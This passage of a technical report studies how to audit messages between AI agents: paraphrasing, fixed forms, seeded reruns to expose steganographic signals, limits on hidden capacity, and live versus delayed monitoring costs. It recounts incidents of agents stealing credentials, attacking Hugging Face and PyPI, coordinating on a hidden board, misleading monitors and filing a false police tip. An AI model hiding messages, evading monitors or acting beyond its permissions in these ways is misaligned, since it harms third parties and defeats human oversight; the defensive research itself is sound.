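The main difficulty for a delayed audit is access because, as Ghanem points out, a company cannot normally inspect another company's models. Each operator could run a probe on its own agents and log the score with each message, but an auditor can't recompute the score from the text. The auditor would have to trust the operator's score, obtain the recorded activations, or rerun the model.

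### Paraphrasing

A warden can also change messages before passing them on. Hopper and colleagues recount that postal censors in the Second World War crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random, in case they carried a code. The modern equivalent is an AI model that paraphrases each message. If the hidden content was in the choice of words, the recipient can no longer read it.

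A paraphraser has to preserve the meaning, however, so it can't remove information that the sender put in the meaning itself. An agent can convey a secret by choosing which of several true facts to mention, and an accurate paraphrase will repeat those facts. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive a warden's changes if those changes stay within certain limits. To prevent this, the warden has to alter messages so much that honest users may also suffer.

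Unlike the tests described above, paraphrasing works only before a message is delivered. The gateway also has to rewrite every message, not just a sample. If the paraphraser writes 100 tokens a second, it adds five seconds to a 500-token message and more than three minutes to a 40-message negotiation. The paraphraser also has to read all the content, so the companies lose much of the confidentiality that sealed messages offer. If it gets a quantity or date wrong in one message out of 10,000, that makes 100 faulty messages a day in the running example.

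Paraphrasing a message also makes it fail the recipient's check against the sender's commitment. The gateway would have to verify the original, commit to the new version, and log both, so that an auditor could tell whether the sender or the paraphraser caused a mistake.

Paraphrasing is easier to justify for explanations and comments than for contract terms, program code or prices, where the exact wording matters. It is also easier to justify when the main concern is a model that has learned to hide messages in its wording, rather than an operator that deliberately helps its agents, because such an operator can choose a scheme that survives paraphrasing.

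### Restricted formats

Security engineers have dealt with hidden channels inside computers for decades. According to Hopper and colleagues, a US Department of Defense guide recommends limiting a channel's capacity and auditing its use when removing it would cost too much. For agents, the most direct way to limit capacity is to replace free text with forms.

Ghanem observes that agents have less room to hide information in tool calls when the tools accept only structured data, strip out spaces or convert inputs to a standard form. A gateway could automatically apply similar rules to messages with almost no delay, and reject any that don't fit. It could also send messages at fixed intervals, so that agents can't signal by waiting. Structured messages also make pooled tests easier, because the auditor can estimate how often each permitted value should occur much more accurately than the probability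 of a whole paragraph.

A fixed form prevents agents from saying anything its designers did not foresee. A form with fields for product, quantity and day has no place for "ten of the pallets have water damage". Agents that can't do their work through the official form may look for another way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did when they turned folder names into messages. A form can therefore reduce how much agents can hide in the recorded channel while giving them a reason to communicate outside it.

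One compromise is to use forms for routine messages and allow free text only for exceptions. Suppose 2% of the day's messages need free text, and the other 98% use the form that lets the sender choose only the delivery day. Hidden capacity falls from 62 megabytes a day to about 1.5, most of it in the 20,000 free-text messages. The auditor can sample those at a higher rate, or the gateway can paraphrase only those messages. The remaining capacity is far more than a price agreement needs, so the companies' prices remain important evidence.

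### Messages made of internal states

Agents can communicate without words. In some experimental systems, one model passes its internal states directly to another. These states are lists of numbers, like the activations that probes read, and passing them directly avoids converting them into text and back.

Gateways, signed receipts and commitments work just as well on such messages, but the messages are larger. If each token's state is 4,096 two-byte numbers, a message equivalent to 500 tokens takes up about 4 megabytes, and the running example produces about 4 terabytes a day instead of 2 gigabytes.

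The harder problem is that an auditor who opens such a message can't read it. A probe might detect a particular topic, and a copy of the receiving model might describe the message in words, but the auditor can't be sure that either has found everything. There is also far more room for hidden content. Each state has 65,536 bits, while the earlier estimate gave the sender one usable bit per token of free text. For now, a contract or marketplace that relies on auditors reading messages has to require text and block exchanges of internal states.

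## Recomputing sampled messages

An auditor can check a message without understanding it. If the operator recorded which model wrote the message, from what input and with what random numbers, the auditor can run the model again and see whether it produces the same words. If it doesn't, somebody may have replaced the text, or the software around the model may have picked certain words to carry a hidden signal.

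### Rerunning one message

A language model gives every possible next token a score. In a common method, the software then adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. It generates the noise from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same noise, so fixing the seed leaves only one correct token at each position.

Suppose an agent has written "We can collect the pallets on", and these are the likeliest next tokens:

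| Next token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Wednesday | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Thursday | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The correct token is "Wednesday". If the two companies have agreed that "Tuesday" means a price rise, the software might send "Tuesday" instead. A reader would notice nothing, but a rerun would reveal the switch. The check has five steps:

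1. Before the agents start, the operator commits to the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the software version and the sampling settings.
2. For each message, the software derives a seed by a fixed formula and logs commitments to the full input, the seed and the message.
3. After the random draw, the operator opens these commitments for the selected messages.
4. The auditor feeds the input and the recorded message to the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position.
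5. The auditor regenerates the noise, works out the correct token at each position and compares it with the recorded one.

In step 4, the model always continues from the recorded text, not from its own output. Otherwise a single different token could lead to a different sentence, and little after it would match.

The operator must not be able to choose the seed, or it could generate a message with many seeds and send a version that carries the signal by chance. Hiding ten bits, enough to name one of 1,024 prices, would take about 1,000 attempts on average, and the chosen message would pass the check. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires random numbers that an attacker can neither choose nor bias, and a limit on retries. In the running example, the formula could hash the previous day's last beacon value with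 the message's sequence number.

### Weights, inputs and hardware

The auditor needs the model's weights or a trusted machine that holds them. Companies that rent a closed model don't have its weights, so the model's developer would have to run the check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the firm running the model must also let customers set the seed, and must either share its sampling code or use a standard version. The paper does not test speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. A firm that uses it would also have to log how the software arrived at each token.

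The auditor also needs the agent's full input, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool results. This input is larger than the message and often more confidential, but nobody has to read it. Rinberg and colleagues propose an isolated verification server with tight limits on what it can send out. Such a server could report only the number and size of the mismatches.

At a temperature of zero, the software adds no noise and always picks the highest-scoring token, so the check needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to test five public services that ran the open model Llama 3.1 8B. One service's results were close to those of the full-precision model, and another's were consistent with the lower precision it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A marketplace could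 require a temperature of zero for all messages, but the text would be less varied.

### Rounding differences

Two machines can get different results from the same computation without any tampering, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is rounded away and the result is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the result is 101. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on its type, its software and how many requests it is handling at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same prompt, without random noise, gave 80 different answers.

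Rounding matters when two tokens are nearly tied, but rarely when one has a clear lead, as "Wednesday" does above. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that honest reruns of four models disagreed on 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, and that 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one mismatch. At those rates, an auditor who insisted on exact matches would reject 4,100 to 8,700 of the 10,000 messages in a daily sample, even if nobody had cheated.

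The auditor therefore has to measure the size of the mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues subtract the recorded token's total from the correct token's total. The difference would be 0.7 if the software had sent "Tuesday". They then average the differences over many tokens. They tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. On the model with the most rounding noise, the method separated text written with the wrong seed from honest text almost perfectly after about 100 tokens. Detecting a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits took about 300 tokens.

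Small changes were much harder to detect on this model. When the honest baseline mixed different types of GPU, the method detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 with an AUROC of only 0.77, even with 10,000 tokens. With matching equipment, a few thousand tokens were enough. Many tokens are so predictable that the noise doesn't change them. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched. An operator that changes only a few words per message therefore leaves little evidence in each one.

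Another approach compares the model's internal numbers instead of its words. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores a fingerprint of the largest activations in the model's last layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the running example, that is about 4 gigabytes a day, twice the size of the text. In the paper's tests, using thresholds that allow for rounding differences, the method made no errors in detecting a changed model, prompt or numerical precision.

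But these fingerprints do not show how the software chose the words. Karvonen and colleagues explain that an operator can write any text, run the model over it, and record fingerprints that match perfectly. Fingerprints can confirm which model an operator ran, but the auditor needs the seed to detect signals hidden in word choice.

### What fits within the tolerance

A check that forgives small mismatches lets an attacker imitate them. Rinberg and colleagues worked out how much an attacker could hide this way. Their attacker controls a server and tries to smuggle out the model's weights in ordinary responses. If the check accepts A(t) different tokens at position *t*, the response can hide at most

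Σ log₂ A(t)

bits, with the sum running over all positions. This limit covers every way of encoding data in the accepted tokens, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

The paper measures the limit on four models, using 500 prompts and responses of up to 500 tokens. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the limit was below 0.5% of the capacity without a check. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If the rate is per token, a 500-token message would produce up to five false flags on average at the first rate, and about one false flag in every 20 messages at the second.

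Rinberg and colleagues also give a tighter estimate of about 0.02 bits per token, because only about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token, usually two. The estimate assumes that the recipient doesn't know the seed and that the sender can't search through many possible texts. They warn that an attacker might find prompts with more of these positions.

The check also has to combine evidence from many messages, and Rinberg and colleagues left users to decide how. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. On honest traffic, the rule raised a false alarm within 250 responses in at least 98% of their test runs. It also completely missed one of their two attacks.

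The paper's own method keeps a running score that starts at 1 and raises an alarm if it reaches 200. The score rises when large mismatches are more common than in honest traffic and falls otherwise. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1% however long the check runs, as long as the prompts, model and equipment resemble those used for calibration.

How well this works depends on whether the attacker knows the seed. An attacker who doesn't know the seed can't tell which tokens are nearly tied after the noise is added, so its changes cause large mismatches. The method caught this attacker in every run, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. An attacker who knows the seed can limit its changes to near-ties. On one model, the method always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. On another, it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within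 250 responses.

An operator that runs its own agents knows the seed, so the second attacker is the better model for two companies that fix prices. A marketplace could keep the seed from the operators by choosing the tokens on a separate machine. A daily sample of 10,000 messages gives an auditor 40 times as much evidence as 250 responses. The larger sample might reveal weaker leaks, but not if the mismatches they cause look just like honest ones.

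The table applies these figures to the running example. The first limit uses 0.5% of the roughly 16 bits a completely free choice of token can carry.

| | Hidden bits per token | Hidden bits per 500-token message | Time to leak a 10-megabyte file, using all the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text without this check | 1 | 500 | Under 4 hours |
| General limit from Rinberg and colleagues | 0.08 | 40 | 2 days |
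| Leak that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues missed | 0.03 | 15 | 5 days |
| Tighter estimate from Rinberg and colleagues | 0.02 | 10 | 8 days |

A tolerant check, like a fixed form, slows the theft of large secrets such as model weights. But even the smallest of these capacities lets a single message specify one of 1,024 prices.

### Exact reruns

The tolerance may be avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness is predictable. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results when the GPU type, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and number of requests in the batch were the same, except where a few routines added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Most of these conditions stay fixed, so the operator mainly has to log the batch size at each step.

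The auditor doesn't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. The tests mostly covered separate parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, plus a complete pass through it. Earlier methods made results independent of batch size and reduced the system's speed by about 20%, but the developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its newer version.

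When reruns are exact, rounding can't explain a mismatch, so a single wrong token is evidence of a fault or tampering. An operator could still try different batch sizes to get the token it wants when two are nearly tied, so the auditor would need a rule for batch sizes as well as for seeds. *ReplayAudit* (2026) also achieved exact reruns, but for further training of models, and only when the two environments matched.

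Other designs don't require the operator to hand over the weights. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the operator proves, for randomly chosen requests, how much its results differed from those of the claimed model. The proof tolerates rounding, so it also leaves some room for hidden data. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proposes proofs for sampled layers of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its authors work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the method commercially.

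### Hidden meanings that pass the check

A perfect match shows that the committed model, given the recorded input, would have written the recorded message, but that message can still pass on secret information. Rinberg and colleagues state that their method does not protect against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. Likewise, if an agent's instructions say "offer Tuesday when the price should go up", the model will write "Tuesday" by itself and every token will match. When Tailor and colleagues prompted models to hide messages in travel advice, the models chose the words themselves, so a rerun would have produced a match.

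The auditor can search the input in such cases for instructions of this kind. The search fails if the operator has trained the code into the model. Comparing the committed weights with the developer's original would reveal the extra training, but not what the model learned from it. An operator could also reword harmless instructions until the model happens to produce the signal. Every version would pass a rerun, so the auditor would need a record of discarded attempts or a rule that fixes the instructions in advance.

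A rerun also doesn't detect false inputs. An operator can invent a search result that steers the model towards a particular answer, and the rerun will use the same invented result. The auditor can compare received messages with the other company's log, but often can't repeat a web search or database query from last month.

### The cost of recomputation

The daily cost is roughly

*p* × *R* × *c*

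where *p* is the sampling rate, *R* is the daily cost of running the agents' models, and *c* is the cost of checking a message relative to producing it. Checking is cheaper per token because the model processes the whole text at once instead of writing one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which used TOPLOC to check work by untrusted computers while training a model, gives a figure of up to 100 times.

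For agents, the length of the input matters more. Suppose that checking a token takes a quarter as much compute as writing it, and that each conversation has 40 messages of 500 tokens. During the conversation, an agent can keep its earlier calculations in memory and process only the newest message. An auditor who draws a single message has to process everything before it, which averages about 10,000 tokens, so checking the message takes about four times as much compute as producing it. If the auditor draws whole conversations, one pass for each of the two agents covers all 40 messages, and *c* falls to about 0.4. This works only if text was added to each agent's input and never removed. If agents delete their earlier reasoning between messages, the auditor needs separate passes.

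At $4 per million tokens written, the models in the running example cost about $2,500 a day to run. Rerunning 10,000 messages a day would cost about $10 if the auditor draws whole conversations and about $100 if it draws single messages. Long instructions, tool results and written reasoning would raise both figures.

An auditor who has to combine evidence from many messages needs far more than the 460 samples that reveal 1% damage in a stored file. If 1% of messages carry hidden data and the auditor needs 100 of them to be sure, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that 12,460 reruns give a 99% chance of including that many. At the same prices, these reruns would cost between about $12 and $130.

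## Delay, cost and detection compared with live monitoring

A delayed audit stops no harm until somebody acts on its findings. In the running example, customers keep overpaying from the first price message until the response. Delayed review can therefore replace live monitoring only where harm takes longer to develop than the audit takes to finish.

### Five stages of delay

Suppose an agent proposes a price at noon on Monday, and that day's random draw selects the message. The audit might then go as follows.

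| Stage | What has to happen | Finished by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The companies publish the day's Merkle root | Midnight | 12 hours |
| Selection | The public draw picks the message | 1 a.m. | 1 hour |
| Review | The companies open the message and an AI reviewer flags it | 3 a.m. | 2 hours |
| Escalation | A person confirms the violation and tells the marketplace | 10 a.m. | 7 hours |
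| Response | The marketplace suspends the agents | Noon | 2 hours |

The detection delay ends when someone able to respond recognises the violation, so here it is 22 hours. The harm lasts until noon on Tuesday. Review takes only two of the 24 hours, so a faster AI reviewer would hardly help. Publishing a root and drawing a sample every hour would save about 11 hours, and having a person on duty at night would save most of another seven hours.

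Sampling delays detection because a day's sample can miss the violation. If the auditor has the same chance *D* of catching an agreement each day, detection takes 1/*D* daily audits on average. With a 1% sample and a recall of 0.8, the average is 1.8 days for an agreement that needs 100 messages a day, 13 days for one that needs ten, and 125 days for one that needs a single message.

Live monitoring removes the logging and selection stages and shortens review to seconds. If the monitor blocks messages by itself, escalation no longer matters much. If it only alerts a person, escalation and response take as long as they would after a delayed review.

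### How fast harm becomes permanent

Some harm grows with time and can be undone. If the price agreement costs customers $20,000 a day, finding it after one day instead of 30 prevents 97% of the loss, and a court can order the companies to repay the rest. Other harm is complete as soon as the message arrives. If an agent sends a customer file to a stranger, detecting it within an hour instead of a month doesn't help those customers, although it can prevent a second leak.

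Agents can do permanent harm quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. The package was available for less than an hour, but 15 systems installed it in that time, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had steps that were just as fast. According to the timeline published by OpenAI, an agent uploaded a specially built dataset at 04:35 on 11 July. Three minutes later, one of Hugging Face's servers opened it and returned secret configuration data. The stolen credentials were on the agents' message board by 05:04. Any delayed review would have been too slow to prevent those steps, but the board had contained earlier warnings. The agents had set it up two and a half days before the upload, and one of them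 had posted 14 working Hugging Face login tokens 19 hours before the upload. A review of the board every few hours would have left time to stop the attack.

Messages between agents can also change recipients' behaviour within minutes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

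Delay does more harm when misconduct spreads between agents. OpenAI reports that after one agent made Hugging Face's server return its secret configuration data, agents in separate evaluations repeated the method, and another agent reused a stolen credential from the board.

Suppose that each cheating agent meets one new agent an hour and that 40% of those new agents start to cheat. One cheating agent at noon would become about 57 by midnight and about 1,600 by 10 a.m. Both rates are invented, and a real network would soon run out of new agents, but the example shows how doubling an audit's delay could far more than double the number of violations. A live monitor that blocks a forbidden action may not stop the spread if other agents can read about the action, because each of them can try a variation.

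### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI's staff and security tools saw signs of trouble several times before the company understood what its agents were doing.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
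| 27 June | A security tool reported agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation that used the board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of Artifactory, the service that hosted the board, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
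| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had disclosed an attack | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of Artifactory credentials | OpenAI investigated, and on 20 July connected its agents to the attack |

About 55 days passed between the sighting in May and the recognition on 20 July. Escalation clearly accounted for some of that delay. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the responders already knew that agents were using the board to move through the network. Stopping the run would have given the company a reason to look for agents in other runs, though it might not have prevented the attack, since those agents could reach the same service. When the service failed a week later, the leaders of the response did not know about the board or its importance. They fixed the flaws they had found, and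 agents built a new board the day after evaluations resumed.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely agrees. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its post from the same day says they "should have" done so.

Part of the delay also came from poor coverage, because OpenAI had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but a weak test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' recall on this kind of behaviour. A page would also have relied on people to respond, and people had already seen the earlier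 warnings.

The response also took time. The final alert came at 12:03 on 19 July. By 14:43, agents had stolen more credentials and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59, they had full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI began removing their accounts and storage areas in the first hours of 20 July. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

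### A false police tip found after 72 days

In another case, the company's delay came mostly from not finding the evidence. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, it reached a site that collects information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and submitted an invented tip, presenting itself as someone who might know about the case.

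Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. Police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The tip had ended up in spam and never reached the centre that checks such information.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the behaviour it found into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands through a basic software flaw, and getting around a fee or access token. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. That is a fair description of the outcome, but in Philadelphia it was largely because the recipient's spam filter caught the tip. If a detective had received the tip in July, an apology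 in October would have come after hours had already been spent on it.

One model submitted the tip through a web form, so it is only indirect evidence about messages between agents. It shows how long a recorded violation can go unnoticed when nobody searches for it. Anthropic stopped the automated process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

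### Holding high-risk messages

An operator can check a few messages before delivery and leave the rest for later. In the running example, suppose that 2,000 messages a day, or 0.2%, either authorise a payment that nobody can reverse or contain customer data. The gateway could handle them as follows:

1. It compares each message with fixed rules, such as a maximum payment or a ban on certain attachments.
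2. If a rule applies, it stores the message and tells both agents that delivery is pending, so that the sender does not send it again.
3. A strong AI reviewer reads the message together with the earlier conversation.
4. The gateway delivers the message if the reviewer clears it, and otherwise passes it to a person.
5. If nobody decides by a deadline, the gateway returns the message undelivered.

The last rule matters because, if the gateway released messages whenever the deadline passed, an agent could flood the queue with harmless requests until a harmful one went through unread.

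Holding one message also affects those that follow. If the gateway holds an offer but delivers a later correction to it, the recipient may act on the correction without having seen the offer. The gateway can avoid this by holding the rest of the conversation too, but it is often simpler to deliver the message immediately and delay its effect, as a clearance period does for a payment.

Holding messages at a gateway works best when the harm requires an action that a simple rule can recognise. A bank transfer is one example, because an agent cannot move the money with a message disguised as a delivery notice. The gateway would hold few of the messages in a price agreement, because agents can disguise those as delivery notices.

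The operator must also decide what happens to an agent after a block. Anthropic's new classifier for high-risk evaluations, described in August 2026, stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Auto mode, a safeguard in the company's coding product, instead tells the agent why it blocked the action and lets it try something else. When researchers replayed parts of the PyPI incident with auto mode, Claude Mythos 5 often tried similar actions with simple changes and was blocked again. Anthropic expects auto mode would have stopped it. A more capable agent might use the explanations to find a version of the action that auto mode allows.

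### Live and offline monitors on the same incidents

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In September, it tested whether several monitors would have caught three of the incidents in which single Claude agents had attacked real systems. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

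| Monitor | When it works | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking monitors for sandbox escapes | Before an action | Reliably caught | Reliably caught | Reliably caught |
| Classifiers for cyberattacks | Live | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | Before an action | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
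| Offline monitor | Afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Flagged after the model described the harm |

Anthropic concluded that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The live blocking monitors did better. The offline monitor did badly because it read the model's misleading reasoning, which could equally mislead a live monitor that read it, so timing alone does not explain the difference.

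The monitors also had different purposes. Anthropic built the blocking monitors after discovering the incidents, specifically to detect attempts to leave a test environment, while the offline monitor mainly looks for catastrophic sabotage. Auto mode may have done badly on the research model because its instructions allowed the normal activities of a hacking exercise, which the attack closely resembled. The offline monitor did better than a live one on that incident.

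The classifiers for cyberattacks show that high detection can come with false alarms. They raised flags within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models had done anything wrong, because the instructions described an attack exercise. A single flag is enough to end a session, so Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in its cybersecurity evaluations, where they would stop legitimate tests.

A fair comparison would run the same monitor on the same text, once live and once after a delay. The live monitor would have only the text so far and would have to return a result quickly, while the delayed monitor could use the whole run. The delayed monitor should therefore be at least as accurate, but the live monitor could prevent the harm it detected.

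### OpenAI's 30-minute target

Before the incident, OpenAI reviewed much of its agents' coding work after the fact. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day, and none of the highest severity in real use. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees could report only what they had noticed, so it is little evidence of the monitor's recall on well-hidden misconduct.

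OpenAI has since moved closer to live monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage system in which small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. The investigators examine the reasoning, actions and sequence of events with increasing amounts of computing power.

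OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity, so the target does not include the time between the agent's action and that point. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within a further 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system surfaces its activity, even if everyone meets the targets.

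On the morning of 11 July, the first secrets were stolen three minutes after the upload, so an hour would have been too long. An hour would have been enough if the system had reacted to the login tokens posted the day before. OpenAI has not published how often it meets the target. It is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when paged staff don't respond, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

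The rule about false positives may matter more than the deadline. On 27 June, responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to stop it unless they could show that the alert was false.

### Limits of live monitoring

A live monitor can read a message and still miss the violation in it. Text that hides a message from a later reader also hides it from a live one, and the companies' agents can send messages by a route that neither sees. A capable agent may also attack the monitor. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained sensor credentials that belonged to a tool meant to detect them.

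Fortune (2026) questions whether reading agents' reasoning is an effective defence, citing AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found that AI-written analysis of the Hugging Face attack often missed key details or was wrong. This criticism applies only partly to live monitoring, because reconstructing what hundreds of agents did over several days is much harder than noticing that one of them has posted stolen passwords. The Mythos 5 incident is better evidence for the concern because the monitor in that case had to judge individual actions.

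Both live and delayed monitoring may become harder. Anthropic warns that more capable models may subvert its monitors, or recognise tests and behave better during them.

Blocking during training may also teach a model to avoid the monitor if the model earns a higher reward whenever the monitor fails to stop it. Anthropic says it modified the live classifier it uses in training to avoid creating this incentive. A delayed review doesn't create the incentive if its results never affect the reward, but it can't stop the action.

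Finally, a live monitor works only if people believe its alerts. In some cases, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Users have more reason to dismiss a monitor that interrupts their work many times a day.

### The price of four schemes

The running example allows a rough comparison of costs. Prices for AI models change often, so the calculation uses round assumptions:

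- A strong AI reviewer costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes. Text it has already read in the same conversation costs a tenth as much.
- A small model for filtering costs $0.10 per million tokens, with the same discount.
- The strong reviewer flags 88% of violating messages and one innocent message in 2,000, which are the combined error rates of the two AI stages in the earlier example of staged review.
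- A person costs $50 an hour and needs an hour for each flag.

If the strong reviewer checks every message live, it has to read each one along with the conversation so far, which averages 9,750 tokens. With a 50-token verdict, that costs about 0.9 cents per message, or $8,600 a day. If the agents write so slowly that the discount for earlier text expires, the cost rises to $52,500 a day. The reviewer flags 588 messages a day, 500 of them innocent, and having people check these costs another $29,400.

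Three-second checks add two minutes to a 40-message negotiation, and the 500 legitimate messages flagged each day wait at least an hour for a person to review them. Because flags arrive at all hours, about 25 people have to be on duty day and night. The operator could save their wages by letting the AI reviewer reject messages on its own, but would then lose those 500 messages a day.

Under delayed review, the strong reviewer reads every conversation once, after it ends. This costs about 10.5 cents per conversation, or about $2,600 for the day's 25,000 conversations. If people check all 588 flags, the total is about $32,000.

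A delayed reviewer can stop after finding enough evidence, but a live reviewer must deal with every flag because each one holds up a message. About 15% of the flags are genuine, so if people check 30 of them at random, they have roughly a 99% chance of recognising at least one message from the price agreement, and the total cost falls to $4,100 a day. This saving applies only to violations that produce many messages. If the day's only violation were a single message, a random check of 30 flags would probably miss it.

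Auditing one message in a hundred means reading 10,000 messages, each with the conversation before it. The reading costs about $525, and six hours of human work on flags brings the total to about $800. Reading the context also reduces confidentiality, because the sampled messages are spread over a third of the day's conversations and the auditor has to open about 18% of all messages. Sampling 250 whole conversations instead exposes only 1% of the traffic and costs $26 in model fees, but the chance of catching an agreement concentrated in a few conversations can be as low as 5%.

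**A small live filter and a strong delayed sample.** The small model reads every message live, for about $150 a day. The gateway holds the 2,000 high-risk messages for review by the strong model, at a cost of $105. After delivery, the strong model reviews a risk-weighted sample of 10,000 messages, half of them drawn from messages that mention a price, for $525. People handle 6 to 15 flags, which brings the total to $1,100 to $1,500.

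| Scheme | Chance of catching the price agreement in one day | Detection delay | Daily cost | Content exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything live | Over 99.9% | Seconds for the machine, an hour or more for a person | $38,000 | All |
| Everything later, people check all flags | Over 99.9% | About a day | $32,000 | All |
| Everything later, people check 30 flags | About 99% | About a day | $4,100 | All |
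| 1% of messages later | 55% | About a day, plus any days the draw misses | $800 | About 18% |
| Small live filter, strong delayed sample | 34% to over 99.9% | Seconds for held messages, about a day or more for others | $1,100 to $1,500 | All to the filter, about a fifth to the strong reviewer |

The low figure in the last row applies when agents know the sampling rule and keep prices out of the messages it is more likely to select. All the detection figures depend on the log being complete and the reviewer's errors being independent.

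Storage costs hardly affect the comparison. The messages, receipts and commitments take up about 2.4 gigabytes a day. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a full year's archive costs about $18 a month. Even if the agents' transcripts were fifty times as large, storing them would cost about $30 a day.

False alarms matter far more. If the strong reviewer flagged 1% of innocent messages, as in some of the earlier examples, checking every flag would cost about $500,000 a day. OpenAI's experience with coding agents suggests that much lower alert rates are possible, but a stricter alert threshold usually misses more violations.

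The only published cost figure from a developer is lower than the estimate for reading everything live. OpenAI puts its monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models it monitors, with large variations between workloads. At that rate, monitoring the agents in the running example, which cost about $2,500 a day to run, would cost about $500 a day. OpenAI keeps the cost down by using numbers that the monitored model already computes in the first stage of monitoring. An outside auditor of two companies' agents normally has no access to those numbers and has to pay for a second model to read the text.

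For the price agreement, live review costs about $34,000 a day more than a delayed review with 30 checked flags, and it mainly saves customers one day of overcharges. If the agents start one such agreement a year, the operator pays about $12 million to prevent one day of overcharges. But for irreversible payments and leaks of customer data, a delayed review prevents none of the first loss. Holding those 2,000 messages costs $105 a day in fees for the strong reviewer and takes about one hour of a person's time.
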